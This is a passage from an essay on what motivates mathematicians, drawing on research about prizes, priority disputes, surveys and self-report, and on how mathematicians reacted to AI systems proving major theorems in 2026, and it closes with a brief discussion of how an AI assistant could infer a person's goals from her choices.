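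| Chance of publishing anything in a given year | Down 11.8 percentage points |
| Chance of a year with exceptionally well-cited papers | Down 15.6 points |
| Chance of a year with papers nobody cites | Up 5.3 points |
| Chance that a paper is in an unfamiliar field | Up 16 to 21 points |

Borjas and Doran measured the last of these by sorting papers into 73 fields and counting those outside a mathematician's two main early fields and any closely related ones. Such papers made up about 5% of each group's output before the medal year, and later rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. Stephen Smale, who won the medal after proving a famous conjecture about high-dimensional shapes, turned to oscillators such as pendulums and springs. His work on them became part of the foundations of chaos theory, though a young physicist had thought the subject absurdly elementary for a great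 mathematician.

It takes longer to write a paper in an unfamiliar field. Borjas and Doran estimate that each one took about 0.2 years more than usual, and for a rough calculation they put the increase in the chance of writing one at 15 percentage points. For someone who publishes four papers a year, the time lost is

4 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.12 years

or 12% of each year. That is about half of the 24% fall in output. The economists suggest that some of the rest was leisure, because people who become better off tend to work less, though publication records can't confirm this. Medallists also receive many invitations, and accepting them takes time.

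The fall in output is consistent with two different motives. Suppose Anna did her early work to win the respect of the best mathematicians. Now she has it, and another theorem would add little, so she works less. Suppose Maria has wanted for years to study the mathematics of vision, as the medallist David Mumford went on to do, but a detour in her thirties might have kept her from winning the medal. Now that she has won, she is free to change subject. Both women now publish less. Anna might also change subject, if she wants a second reputation or no longer minds failing.

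Status also matters in Maria's story, since she put off what interested her most until her position was secure. But for her, status was a means of pursuing her interests, whereas people who say that mathematicians are "really" after status usually mean that they do mathematics to gain it.

The move to new fields seems to support Maria's story slightly. Someone who still craved admiration would do better to stay in her strongest field, especially as the medallists' later papers attracted fewer citations each than the contenders'. Someone who had all the admiration she wanted could rest, which is easier than learning a new subject in middle age. We could test the two stories by looking at what medallists read and talked about before they won. If the medal allowed medallists to pursue an interest they already had, their letters and lectures should sometimes show signs of it years earlier.

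Chan and colleagues, whom Borjas and Doran cite, found the opposite pattern among economists, who became more productive after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. Borjas and Doran suspect that a committee of economists can often tell who has promising work under way. They also point out that a prize can bring research funds, which economists need more than mathematicians do. These explanations are plausible, but the result still counts against a general rule that scientists ease off once they have won enough respect.

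### Quarrels over who was first

Few scientists win medals, but many want credit for their discoveries. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton examined disputes over credit going back to Galileo. In the best-known dispute, Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus.

Priority disputes often arose after both people had solved the problem independently. Newton and Leibniz, for example, had each worked out the calculus. If they had wanted only the answer, or the satisfaction of finding it themselves, they would have had no reason to fight. Recognition is the obvious remaining motive, but some disputants also believed that a rival had stolen their work, and people can resent theft without caring much about fame.

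Merton argued that science as an institution values original contributions above everything else, and that a scientist learns she has made one when her colleagues recognise it. She may then fight for credit because she wants to have done something original and needs other people to confirm it, as in Aristotle's account of honour. Merton didn't think that scientists were unusually vain, since many who fought for credit were modest in other respects, and friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in.

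Gross goes further in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, arguing that there is no objective moment of discovery and that scientists decide afterwards who discovered what by how they read one another's articles. His example is the dispute between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over the brain hormone TRF. If he is right, a scientist who wants to be the discoverer of something needs other people's agreement, even if she doesn't care whether they admire her. This seems less true of mathematics, where a complete, dated proof settles most questions, though people can still argue over whether an early sketch was a proof.

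Merton also described a more generous case, in which Euler held back his own work on a problem so that Lagrange, then 23, could publish first and receive the credit. Euler evidently cared about more than his own reputation, though he presumably thought credit was worth having, since he gave it as a gift. Darwin disliked the idea of writing in order to be first, but admitted that he would be annoyed if somebody else published his theory before he did.

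Historians hear more about people who fought for credit than about those who let the matter drop and moved on to another problem. Merton's cases therefore show that people who loved their subjects could also want recognition very strongly, but we can't infer from them how common that wish is.

### A million dollars and few takers

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann guessed in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. According to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, very few mathematicians are working on it, despite the prize.

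It is tempting to conclude that mathematicians don't care about money. But James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, says that he doesn't have any good idea of how to get started. Suppose that ten years of full-time work would give him a 1 in 100,000 chance of a proof. The expected prize is then

$1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $10

or a dollar a year. A mathematician who cared about nothing but money would ignore the problem, and so would one who didn't care about money at all.

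The same reasoning applies to other motives. Whoever proves the hypothesis will be famous, but someone who wants fame has better ways to pursue it. Someone who wants to understand the primes will learn more by working on questions where progress is possible. Even a solver who enjoys being stuck needs something to try. Scientific American reports that mathematicians look for problems in a "sweet spot", hard enough for others to care about and easy enough to make some headway. Being able to make headway suits people with almost any motive. Wanting a problem that others care about sounds more like a concern for status, but colleagues' interest also helps a mathematician judge which problems will teach them something.

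Mathematicians still care whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though they neglect the problem itself. They have written hundreds of papers on what follows if it is. Maynard and Larry Guth of MIT made the biggest advance related to it in decades, slightly tightening the known limits on how far the zeros can be from the line. Maynard describes this as a workaround for not knowing how to solve the real problem.

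To learn how prize money affects people's choice of problems, we would have to compare problems of similar difficulty with and without a prize. For example, someone could count the papers published before and after 2000 on each of the seven problems for which the Clay Institute offered a million dollars, and compare them with the counts for equally hard problems that it left off the list. The comparison would be most informative for problems that people had some hope of solving.

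### Gold, ribbon and puzzle

In *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization*, Lam (2010) asked scientists at five leading British research universities directly about their motives, using 36 interviews and an online survey that 735 scientists answered. She sorted the motives into three groups: "gold" for money, "ribbon" for reputation and career rewards, and "puzzle" for the satisfaction of the work. She asked about commercial activities, such as patenting inventions and starting companies, so her results apply only indirectly to people who prove theorems.

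Many scientists did commercial work to raise money for their research and professional goals, and many also said that they enjoyed the problems it gave them. A much smaller proportion thought that personal income was important.

The mixture of motives depended on how the scientists felt about business. Those who believed in keeping science and commerce apart tended to treat commercial work as a means to scientific recognition. Those who identified with business enjoyed the work for itself and also wanted the money. Nearly half of the scientists who did commercial work fell between these groups. They were firmly committed to academic values but also curious about the commercial problems, and some wanted to do good. So two scientists who file similar patents may differ in whether they see the work as a means or an end.

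Lam's "ribbon" category covers several things that we need to distinguish. Suppose a chemist licenses an invention to pay for another two years of work on a question that fascinates her. Lam's scheme would probably count the research money as ribbon, because research funds come with academic success. But the chemist might want the money only to answer her question. The survey doesn't show what she wants from the research, so the large number of ribbon-seekers overestimates how many scientists are after respect.

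Psychologists have written questionnaires that come closer to this last step. Teresa Amabile and colleagues published one in 1994, which Macmillan's *Work Preference Inventory* reproduces for students. It has 30 statements, half about intrinsic motivation and half about extrinsic, and people rate how true each one is of them from 1 to 4. One statement is that there is no point in doing a good job if nobody else knows about it, so rating it amounts to running the removal test on oneself. Two others separate achievement from admiration, since one is about wanting to find out how good you can be at your work and the other is about wanting other people to find out.

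Students average about 45 out of 60 on the intrinsic scale and 39 on the extrinsic one. These averages don't show that interest is the stronger motive, since different statements would have produced different averages. According to Macmillan, the two scores have little correlation. If ambition crowded out interest, people with high scores on one scale would tend to have low scores on the other. So, as far as people can judge their own motives, knowing that a mathematician is ambitious hardly helps us predict how much she enjoys mathematics.

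### What contributors say and what they do

Surveys are more useful when researchers can also see how the same people behave. In a 2012 study, Yla Tausczik and James Pennebaker surveyed users of MathOverflow about their motives and compared the answers with records of what those users had posted. MathOverflow is a website where people ask and answer questions about research mathematics. Contributors aren't paid, but other users vote on their posts, and the votes add up to a public reputation score.

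The users' behaviour suggested that building a reputation was an important incentive, though they did not say so in the survey. Their stated desire to help others depended on their expertise, but the importance of reputation did not.

This is some evidence that people understate their wish for status, but other explanations are possible. Someone who answers questions because she enjoys it will collect points, and may start to care about them because she has so many. She may also treat them as a score in a game, or as a sign that her answers were correct. Deci's experiments suggest that telling people they are competent helps them stay interested in a puzzle. A user who responds to points because they show she is competent is responding to other people's approval, but she may value the mathematics.

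A change at Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, came closer to a removal test. The site had shown everyone how many points each comment received, but then hid the score from everyone except the comment's author. *Status Motivations* (Vesco, 2017) found that users posted fewer comments overall after the change. High-status users posted fewer helpful comments, while low-status users cut back only on unhelpful ones.

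Vesco wanted to know whether the users valued status for itself or for what it could get them. He built a simulation with two types of people, "egoists" who want recognition as an end and "pragmatists" who want it as a route to resources, and varied the proportions. He concluded that only a mixture of both could explain the pattern on the real site. That conclusion depends on the simulation's assumptions about how each type would behave, which are hard to check. Hiding the scores also made it harder for readers to find the best comments, so the site may have become less useful to people who had no interest in status.

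The simpler and more secure result is that people contributed less when public scores disappeared, but didn't stop. Some of the commenting must have depended on the scores, though much of it didn't. People who kept commenting could still have wanted status, since a clever remark can impress readers who don't see its score.

### How far to trust what people say

The MathOverflow users may have been hiding their wish for a reputation, or may not have known about it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected them, nearly all said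 no.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed Norman Maier's experiment on problem-solving. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Many solved the problem within a minute, but most of them didn't mention the hint and said the idea had just come to them.

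Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what would be a sensible reason for it. An onlooker would guess much the same reason. If so, a mathematician who is asked why she went into number theory may answer "because it is beautiful" since that seems a sensible reason to study it. Her answer could be true, but she might have given it even if the real cause was a teacher's praise.

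They accepted that people know things about themselves that onlookers don't, including what they are paying attention to, how they feel and what they plan to do, so some self-reports are still useful. The woman with the dominoes can tell us that she is enjoying herself and that she doesn't intend to look up the answer, but we should trust her less about what made her that sort of person. It may therefore be better to ask mathematicians what they were thinking about an hour ago, or whether they would publish anonymously, than to ask why they do mathematics.

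People may also give the answer that makes them look good. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, Merton observed that scientists are supposed to be humble as well as original, which makes it awkward for them to admit how much they want credit. The general public seems to share this attitude. *People think of others as more prosocial when they are motivated by aesthetic goals* (Agrawal and Schachner, 2022) described pairs of characters to 360 participants. In the key pair, both characters did the same thing, such as mathematics, painting, exercise or eating, but one did it for its own value and the other as a means to an end. Participants chose which character was more compassionate, or which was more selfish or manipulative.

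For every activity, participants tended to see the character who did it for its own value as more compassionate and less selfish. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable result afterwards. They suggest that people take such behaviour as a sign of an emotional nature. The characters were fictional, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone adjusts what they say about themselves. But it shows that a person who says "I just love the problem" is likely to make a better impression than one who says "I want to be famous".

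This affects how much we can learn from each answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems say so, that 80% of those who mainly want recognition give the same answer, and that everyone else admits to wanting recognition. If a mathematician says she mainly wants to solve problems, the odds that she does rise by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, whereas if she admits to wanting recognition, the odds that she mainly wants it rise by a factor of 0.20/0.05, or 4. Admitting to wanting recognition is therefore much stronger evidence of motive than claiming to want to solve problems, even though most people who make that claim mean it.

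Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to impress others, but people who want to think well of themselves may still choose the flattering answer. Lam's scientists may have found it easy to admit to wanting the ribbon because it included money for research, which is respectable to want. The scientists who told her they wanted personal income gave a less flattering answer, at least by traditional academic standards. They also said they enjoyed the puzzles, and their frankness about money makes that answer a little more believable.

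## Mathematicians' own accounts, before and after AI proofs

Mathematicians have often written about why they do mathematics and, like anyone else, they have reasons to give a flattering answer. Their accounts are most useful when the writer admits something awkward, or when we can compare the writer's stated reasons with what he gave up.

### Hardy and Thurston

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy named three main motives for research. The first is curiosity, without which he thought the others would come to nothing. The second is professional pride, including the shame a craftsman feels when his work is unworthy of his talent. The third is ambition, the desire for reputation and for the position or money it brings. Hardy wrote that he would not believe a mathematician who claimed to have worked mainly to benefit humanity. He recalled that as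 a boy he had no passion for mathematics and saw it as a way to beat other boys in examinations.

Few people would invent that last detail, so we can probably take his word that ambition got him started. We learn more about the adult from what he wrote about growing old. By 1940 he was in his sixties and felt he could no longer do original work. He still had his reputation and could read as many of other people's theorems as he liked. Yet he opened the book by calling it a "melancholy experience" to write about mathematics, because he thought a mathematician's job was to prove new theorems.

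As Hardy grew old, he lost the ability to make discoveries but kept his understanding and his standing, and he was miserable. He must therefore have wanted something besides understanding and standing, unless he wanted even more standing than he had. We can't tell whether he missed discovery itself or the pride of working at the level of his talent. The shame he describes resembles what Ryan and Deci call introjected motivation, which they class as extrinsic.

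In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, describes his early work on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He proved one dramatic theorem after another, which took problems away from other mathematicians. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, though he thought plenty of good questions remained. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes his conclusion. He had assumed "that what people wanted was to know the answers", but found that they wanted personal understanding more.

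If Thurston's colleagues had wanted only answers, they should have been delighted to get so many. But few of them could follow his proofs, so they got the answers without much explanation. He also attributed the exodus to mathematicians' desire and need for credit, since he was proving the theorems before others could. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more of his time explaining how he thought, and the field flourished. His explanations helped people understand the subject, and they also equipped people to prove theorems of their own and get credit for them. His experience therefore rules out a desire for answers alone, but it doesn't show whether his colleagues wanted understanding, discovery, credit or all three.

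### Perelman and Rice

Grigori Perelman proved a conjecture of Thurston's about three-dimensional spaces in papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. The proof also settled a special case, the Poincaré conjecture, for which the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars. Perelman refused the Fields Medal in 2006, telling the New Yorker that it was irrelevant to him and that if the proof was correct, he needed no other recognition. In 2010 he also refused the million dollars. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that he thought the award unjust because Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, had contributed no less than he had.

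Perelman turned down the prizes, which shows much better than anything he could have said that he hadn't worked for money or public honours. He may still have cared about respect. His phrase "no other recognition" doesn't rule out wanting recognition from the few people able to check the proof, and they may have been the only people whose opinion he valued. He also cared who got the credit, but he wanted more of it to go to someone else, as Euler did for Lagrange.

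Perelman resigned from his research institute in St Petersburg in 2005 and has published no mathematics since. He told the New Yorker that he was disappointed by the field's ethical standards. A crude removal test would suggest that he had been working for his colleagues' respect, since he stopped once he no longer respected them. But he might have loved the problems for themselves as long as he could share them with people he trusted. He had also just solved the problem he had spent years on, and might not have wanted another. He may still do mathematics at home without publishing it.

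Marjorie Rice was a homemaker in San Diego with no mathematical training beyond school. In 1975 she read Martin Gardner's Scientific American column about convex pentagons that tile the plane, meaning that copies of one pentagon can cover it without gaps or overlaps. Gardner described eight types, which experts believed was the full list, and then another reader found a ninth. Rice invented her own notation, worked in her kitchen, and by the end of 1977 had found four more. She reportedly covered her drawings when anyone came by. She later recalled thinking how wonderful it must be to discover beautiful patterns that nobody had seen before.

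Rice apparently wanted to discover something, and part of the attraction was being the first to see it. Gardner had already explained the known tilings and she went looking for new ones, so she doesn't seem to have wanted only to understand pentagons. She wasn't working for money or a job, and she can't have been showing off while she hid her drawings. She did send her results to Gardner, perhaps for his approval, or perhaps because an amateur has few other ways to find out whether she is right. We know about Rice only because she wrote to him. Amateurs who told nobody would be even better evidence, but they leave no record.

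### What AI systems proved in 2026

The people in these four cases lost, refused or never had something that most professional mathematicians get from their work. In 2026 the whole profession faced a similar change, because AI systems began to produce the theorems.

AI proofs have a small precedent from the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check thousands of cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The proof settled whether the theorem was true, but many mathematicians were unhappy. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) quotes Thurston's view that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

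Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, gave a lecture in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia and finished the accompanying notes in October. When he began preparing the lecture in early May, he thought he would need several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research. Later that month, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, AI systems proved the cycle double cover conjecture, about loops in networks, and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial equations, in dimensions above two. OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems at the start of August. In September, it released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force can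 break down in finite time. Williamson describes this as one of the Clay problems.

According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, in December 2025 the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he was reporting that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

Someone who wanted only to see these problems solved should have been content. The table shows how people with other motives should react when a problem they care about is solved, again assuming each person has only one motive.

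| What she wants | A colleague proves it and explains the proof | An AI system gives a readable proof | An AI system gives a proof nobody can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| That somebody prove it | Content | Content | Content |
| To understand it | Content once she has read it | Content once she has read it | Looks for an explanation |
| To discover the proof | Disappointed, tries another problem | Disappointed, fears for the next problem too | Disappointed, but may look for a proof people can follow |
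| To be first | Disappointed, tries another problem | Disappointed, fears for the next problem too | The same |
| Credit | Disappointed, tries another problem | Disappointed, fears for the next problem too | Explains it, if that earns credit |
| A livelihood | Little affected | Worried | Worried, unless somebody will pay her to explain it |

Mathematicians' reactions to a readable AI proof show whether they want to understand or to discover. Other motives are harder to tell apart, because a mathematician would be upset in much the same way whether she feared never being first again, no longer getting credit or losing her job.

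### Tao's list of goals

Terence Tao of UCLA, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, gave a public lecture at the same congress about what mathematicians want from mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, offers a partial list of goals:

- solving open problems, both pure and applied;
- developing new theories, structures and techniques;
- understanding the world;
- building a community of mathematicians and keeping it going;
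- training young mathematicians, who will then decide where the subject goes;
- adding to a shared body of knowledge;
- creating beautiful work that lasts.

Tao argues that these goals used to go together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique. Other people gathered to study it and taught it to students, and eventually somebody wrote a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore aim at one or two of the goals and expect progress on the rest. This also explains why it has been so hard to tell what they want. People with different goals behaved the same way, like the impatient and contented solvers, who both value an evening with a puzzle at 7.

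An AI system can now deliver a solution without the other things mathematicians need from it. Tao identifies these by revising the goal of solving as many problems as possible. He first adds that somebody must verify the solutions, because they have to be correct. But a computer can verify a proof that no human understands, so he adds that mathematicians must be able to explain the result to one another, absorb it into their own work, and finally make it part of the standard theory that students learn. He thinks this last stage is the most valuable part of the process and the least suited to AI.

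Tao's experience suggests that a polished explanation may not be enough for understanding. As a young man he struggled with a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. He worries that AI will remove the awkward passages that show readers where the difficulty lies. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked until they "figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

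Tao's list includes neither enjoyment nor reputation, but mathematicians may still want both. He is listing the goals of a community, and a hospital's list of goals wouldn't include its surgeons' salaries either. Tao also distinguishes the goals mathematicians announce from those they pursue in practice, and he urges them to care less about being first to solve a problem, which suggests that they care about it now.

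### People who miss understanding

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, he predicts that mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get to work at once. They would ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then ask about their own pet obsessions, and keep at it until they understood.

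Litt is offering mathematicians something like the friend's solution, on a larger scale, and he expects them to accept it. This fits Aristotle's view that knowing is more pleasant than inquiring. The woman with the dominoes would decline, at least until she had finished her puzzle. Litt is probably right about the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician might gladly accept an explanation of a problem she has no hope of solving and resent an explanation of one she expected to solve next month.

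Some mathematicians have already behaved as Litt predicts. Williamson and four colleagues were looking for the largest hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, inside a certain network of permutations. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for good computer programs, ran overnight and produced a program that did much better than anything they had found. They didn't know why it worked, so they spent several days turning it into a construction that people could understand. Williamson also cites Sang-il Oum's explanation of OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, and a paper in which nine mathematicians, including Litt and Timothy Gowers, comment on the unit distance result.

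All these people had an answer and then looked for the reasons behind it. They may have had other motives, since an explanation can be published, and Williamson's group needed to understand the program to prove that it worked in every case. Still, they didn't abandon the problems the way Thurston's colleagues abandoned foliations.

However, mathematicians only want to understand a proof if the theorem interests them. Tao reports that websites collecting open problems have received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), the transcript of a panel at the congress, Ravi Vakil of Stanford says he won't check the ones people send him because "It's not fun." Hume similarly observed that mathematicians ignore most of the algebra they could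 do.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers told the same panel that he doesn't think theorems have intrinsic value, though mathematicians value them. His goal is to learn new mathematics every day, and he will use AI as long as it helps. He was pleased that within about a week of the unit distance result, people had used its ideas to settle the sum-product problem. So he values AI proofs partly as a means to understanding, though he might want the understanding for its own sake.

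*Understanding AI* quotes Gowers, another Fields medallist, as fearing that the literature could expand enormously while no community of experts shares an understanding of it. Almost all of mathematics would then resemble the forgotten areas in old papers that nobody reads. A guide in Litt's library wouldn't fully relieve this fear, because each visitor could understand a different theorem and have nobody to discuss it with.

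Many mathematicians stressed understanding just as AI made theorems easier to produce, and the timing is suspicious. David Bessis, a former research mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, admits in *The fall of the theorem economy* that this sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse", but he replies that Thurston and others had been stressing understanding for years. That partly answers the suspicion, since Thurston couldn't have been defending himself against AI in 1994.

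But for most of that time mathematicians gave their best jobs and prizes to people who proved hard theorems. Bessis and Williamson both say that understanding is difficult to measure and that proof was a good proxy for it. According to Bessis, anyone who solved a big conjecture had almost certainly had a genuinely new idea. This explains why a hiring committee might count theorems, but it is a less convincing explanation of Hardy's contempt for exposition, which he called work for "second-rate minds" in a passage Bessis quotes. People who explain theorems spread understanding more directly than people who prove them, so a profession that wanted understanding above all should have admired the explainers more.

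### People who miss discovery

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, writes in *Math after AI*, on Windows on Theory, that for a very long time his favourite activity was to sit and think about mathematical questions, often in front of a blank sheet of paper. He believes that nobody would stay in the profession if they didn't find this process satisfying. AI has left some mathematicians excited and others grieving, and he feels both emotions. This makes sense if he wants both the answers, which are arriving faster than ever, and the experience of looking for them, which may be harder to come by.

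Other mathematicians are trying to give AI only the work they don't mind not doing themselves. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he pays $200 a month for an AI tool that searches the literature and fills gaps in his proofs. Before he asks it to prove anything, he has a picture of the project and the methods he wants to use. He wants it to help him process his own ideas faster, not replace them. If he wanted only to understand, it shouldn't matter much whose ideas they were. But he is also a student who will soon need a job, and employers will want to know what he can do himself.

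Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, said at a press conference for the prizewinners that people would continue to supply new theories and ideas while AI worked out technical details, according to Understanding AI. He expected mathematicians to keep redefining what counted as a detail, and said that the joy of studying mathematics would not change. His fellow medallist Jacob Tsimerman doubts that AI will stop at details. He points out that people used to say it would never do research mathematics, and now they say it won't build theories. If Tsimerman is right, people who mainly want to understand mathematics will have plenty to do, but those who want to make discoveries may only be able to rediscover what AI has already found.

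Steven Strogatz, one of the panel's hosts, asked whether mathematics would still be fun if AI systems could solve problems, ask questions and explain the answers better than people. Vakil was sceptical of the premise, but he later compared discovery to being the first human to see a lake on a new island, which he thought would bring joy even if a drone could have flown over it. The comparison suits Rice's kind of pleasure quite well, because if part of the thrill is that nobody has seen a pattern before, a mathematician could still feel it as the first person to understand an AI proof.

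Whether rediscovery is good enough depends on what people get from the struggle. Kontorovich gives his students three examples of using a forklift: one person loads heavy pallets onto a truck, another moves pallets to learn to drive it, and a third takes it to the gym to lift weights. The third defeats the purpose of going to the gym, just as a student who gets AI to do her homework defeats the purpose of the homework, which was meant to build her stamina for frustration.

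This is a good argument for doing homework, but it treats the work as a means of training the mind. Strogatz objected to a similar defence of school geometry, saying that people can play football because it is "the beautiful game" as well as to exercise their legs. Someone who wanted only the training could stop once she had enough of it, whereas someone engaged in what Nguyen calls striving play wants the struggle itself. She could get that struggle from a problem AI solved long ago, as long as she didn't look at the answer. She already does something similar with the dominoes.

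Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study told the panel that mathematicians often know what is right long before they fill in the details, and that gaining this intuition is the most enjoyable part of research. He compares his work to exploring a landscape and then telling colleagues a good story about it. If other mathematicians feel the same way, they might be happy to leave the proofs to AI, but learning what is true from an AI system before developing their own intuition would spoil the part they enjoy most.

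### Being first, and getting the credit

Shortly after leaving academia, Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk. He was too busy to write it up and hoped that some bright young mathematician would. He now thinks this was stupid, because by claiming the result he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Others could still have had the pleasure of finding a full proof or understanding the theorem. His account is only weak evidence that other mathematicians wanted credit, though, since few people may have read the slide and fewer still may have cared.

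Something similar happened in public early in 2026. A group of volunteers had been working for years on a computer-checkable version of Maryna Viazovska's proofs about how densely spheres can pack in 8 and 24 dimensions. Math Inc, an AI company, produced one first. Its 200,000 lines were of little use for understanding the proofs or building on them, so plenty of work remained. But Bessis reports that the volunteers were furious and saw no reward left in cleaning up the company's work. Part of their anger was about fairness, as in some of Merton's priority disputes, because the company had drawn on their earlier work and gone silent until its announcement.

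On another occasion Bessis was happy not to be first. Just after having what he thought was his most creative idea, he found that it was essentially equivalent to an old construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He describes a flash of meaning and still regards this as the high point of his career. Being second may have been easier to accept because the same idea helped him solve a classical conjecture, which permanently raised his standing.

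Venkatesh shared a memory with the panel that suggests wanting to be the best is not what keeps people in mathematics. When he arrived at graduate school, he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was. He concluded that he would never be as good as them, but that the field was beautiful and he was happy to spend his life in it anyway. He sees no reason why people should feel differently about AI. But Venkatesh won a Fields Medal in 2018, so he never had to spend his career as the lesser mathematician he expected to be. Many mathematicians do, and they carry on, but they can usually still find a problem that the best mathematicians haven't worked on, and AI systems may not leave them any.

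If mathematicians took Tao's advice and gave more credit for explaining proofs and less for finding them first, we would learn about their motives from how their work changed. People who care mainly about understanding would have little reason to change what they do. A sudden increase in expositions would suggest that many had been choosing their work for the credit, although some might always have wanted to write expositions but held back because it earned them too little credit.

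### Fear for a livelihood

Most mathematicians do mathematics for a living, so if AI takes over their problems, they have to worry about money as well. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an anecdotal forum post, a mathematician describes colleagues who fear for their jobs and others who are distressed that their life's work may no longer matter. Bessis cites Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who wonders how long research mathematics will last as a profession outside the most elite institutions. Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, is concerned that people are using AI as a pretext to cut research funding and graduate places.

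This fear makes it hard to infer people's motives from their reactions. Suppose that a professor with a permanent job and a postdoc without one both love understanding mathematics, and that a readable AI proof is worth 3 to each of them. The professor has nothing to lose and is pleased. The postdoc thinks the proof has hurt her chances of a job, a loss of 5, so she ends up at −2. An onlooker who compared their reactions would conclude that only the professor loved understanding. Many of the prominent optimists have secure positions, and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious.

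Fear of losing a job doesn't show that someone does mathematics for the money either. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that people need ample opportunity to study and think about mathematics to achieve its goals, whatever those are. Most researchers get that opportunity through a salaried job. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product, and complains that nobody pays for the product directly. A mathematician who cares only about understanding has therefore needed theorems to earn a living, and may be as alarmed as anyone to see AI produce them cheaply.

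Some of those with secure positions are unhappy too. Tsimerman announced on the day he received his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do. His move doesn't show that mathematics was only a means for him, because he might love it and still think AI safety matters more. According to Plus Magazine (2026), one medallist ended his lecture at the congress by saying that some version of mathematics as it exists today would be lost, and that "it's ok to grieve that". Bessis had no academic job to lose, but part of him is sad that a way of life and a set of values he had already left may disappear. So at least some of the grief isn't about income, though it may be partly about standing.

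The mathematicians who have spoken publicly may not be typical. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 people at a prestigious conference, and *From Solvers to Research* says its examples were chosen deliberately. A survey of a random sample would help, especially if it asked mathematicians what they had done, such as whether they had stopped working on a problem after AI solved it, whether they had read the proof, and whether they had reacted differently when a colleague beat them to a result.

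Retired mathematicians would be worth asking separately because they no longer depend on mathematics for income, though they may still care about their reputations. Amateurs like Rice have neither a salary nor a professional reputation at stake. Those who lose interest in a problem when they hear that AI has solved it probably wanted to be first or to find something new. Those who ask to see the proof want to understand it, and those who avoid looking at it and keep working want to find the answer themselves or just enjoy looking for it.

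## Inferring a person's goals from their choices

How an AI assistant should help someone with a problem depends on why she is working on it. Suppose the woman with the dominoes has an assistant whose only evidence of her goals is a record of how she spends her evenings. She works on puzzles for about eight hours a week and turns down films and dinners to do so. Several goals fit that record, and each calls for different help.

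| What she wants | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the answer | The answer, with a clear explanation | A new puzzle before she has understood this one |
| To solve it herself | A small hint when she is badly stuck | The answer |
| The pleasure of solving | A harder puzzle | Ten more puzzles with the same trick |
| Status | An audience, such as a puzzle club | A puzzle nobody has heard of |

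Another year of records of her hours wouldn't help the assistant choose among the four goals, because all four predict the same hours. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others, since she can put aside a puzzle that is too hard for her but can't forget an answer the assistant has told her.

Reward learning means using a person's choices to estimate what she wants, so that an AI system can pursue it. Developers train chatbots with a version of this in which people compare pairs of replies.

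### Treating a means as an end

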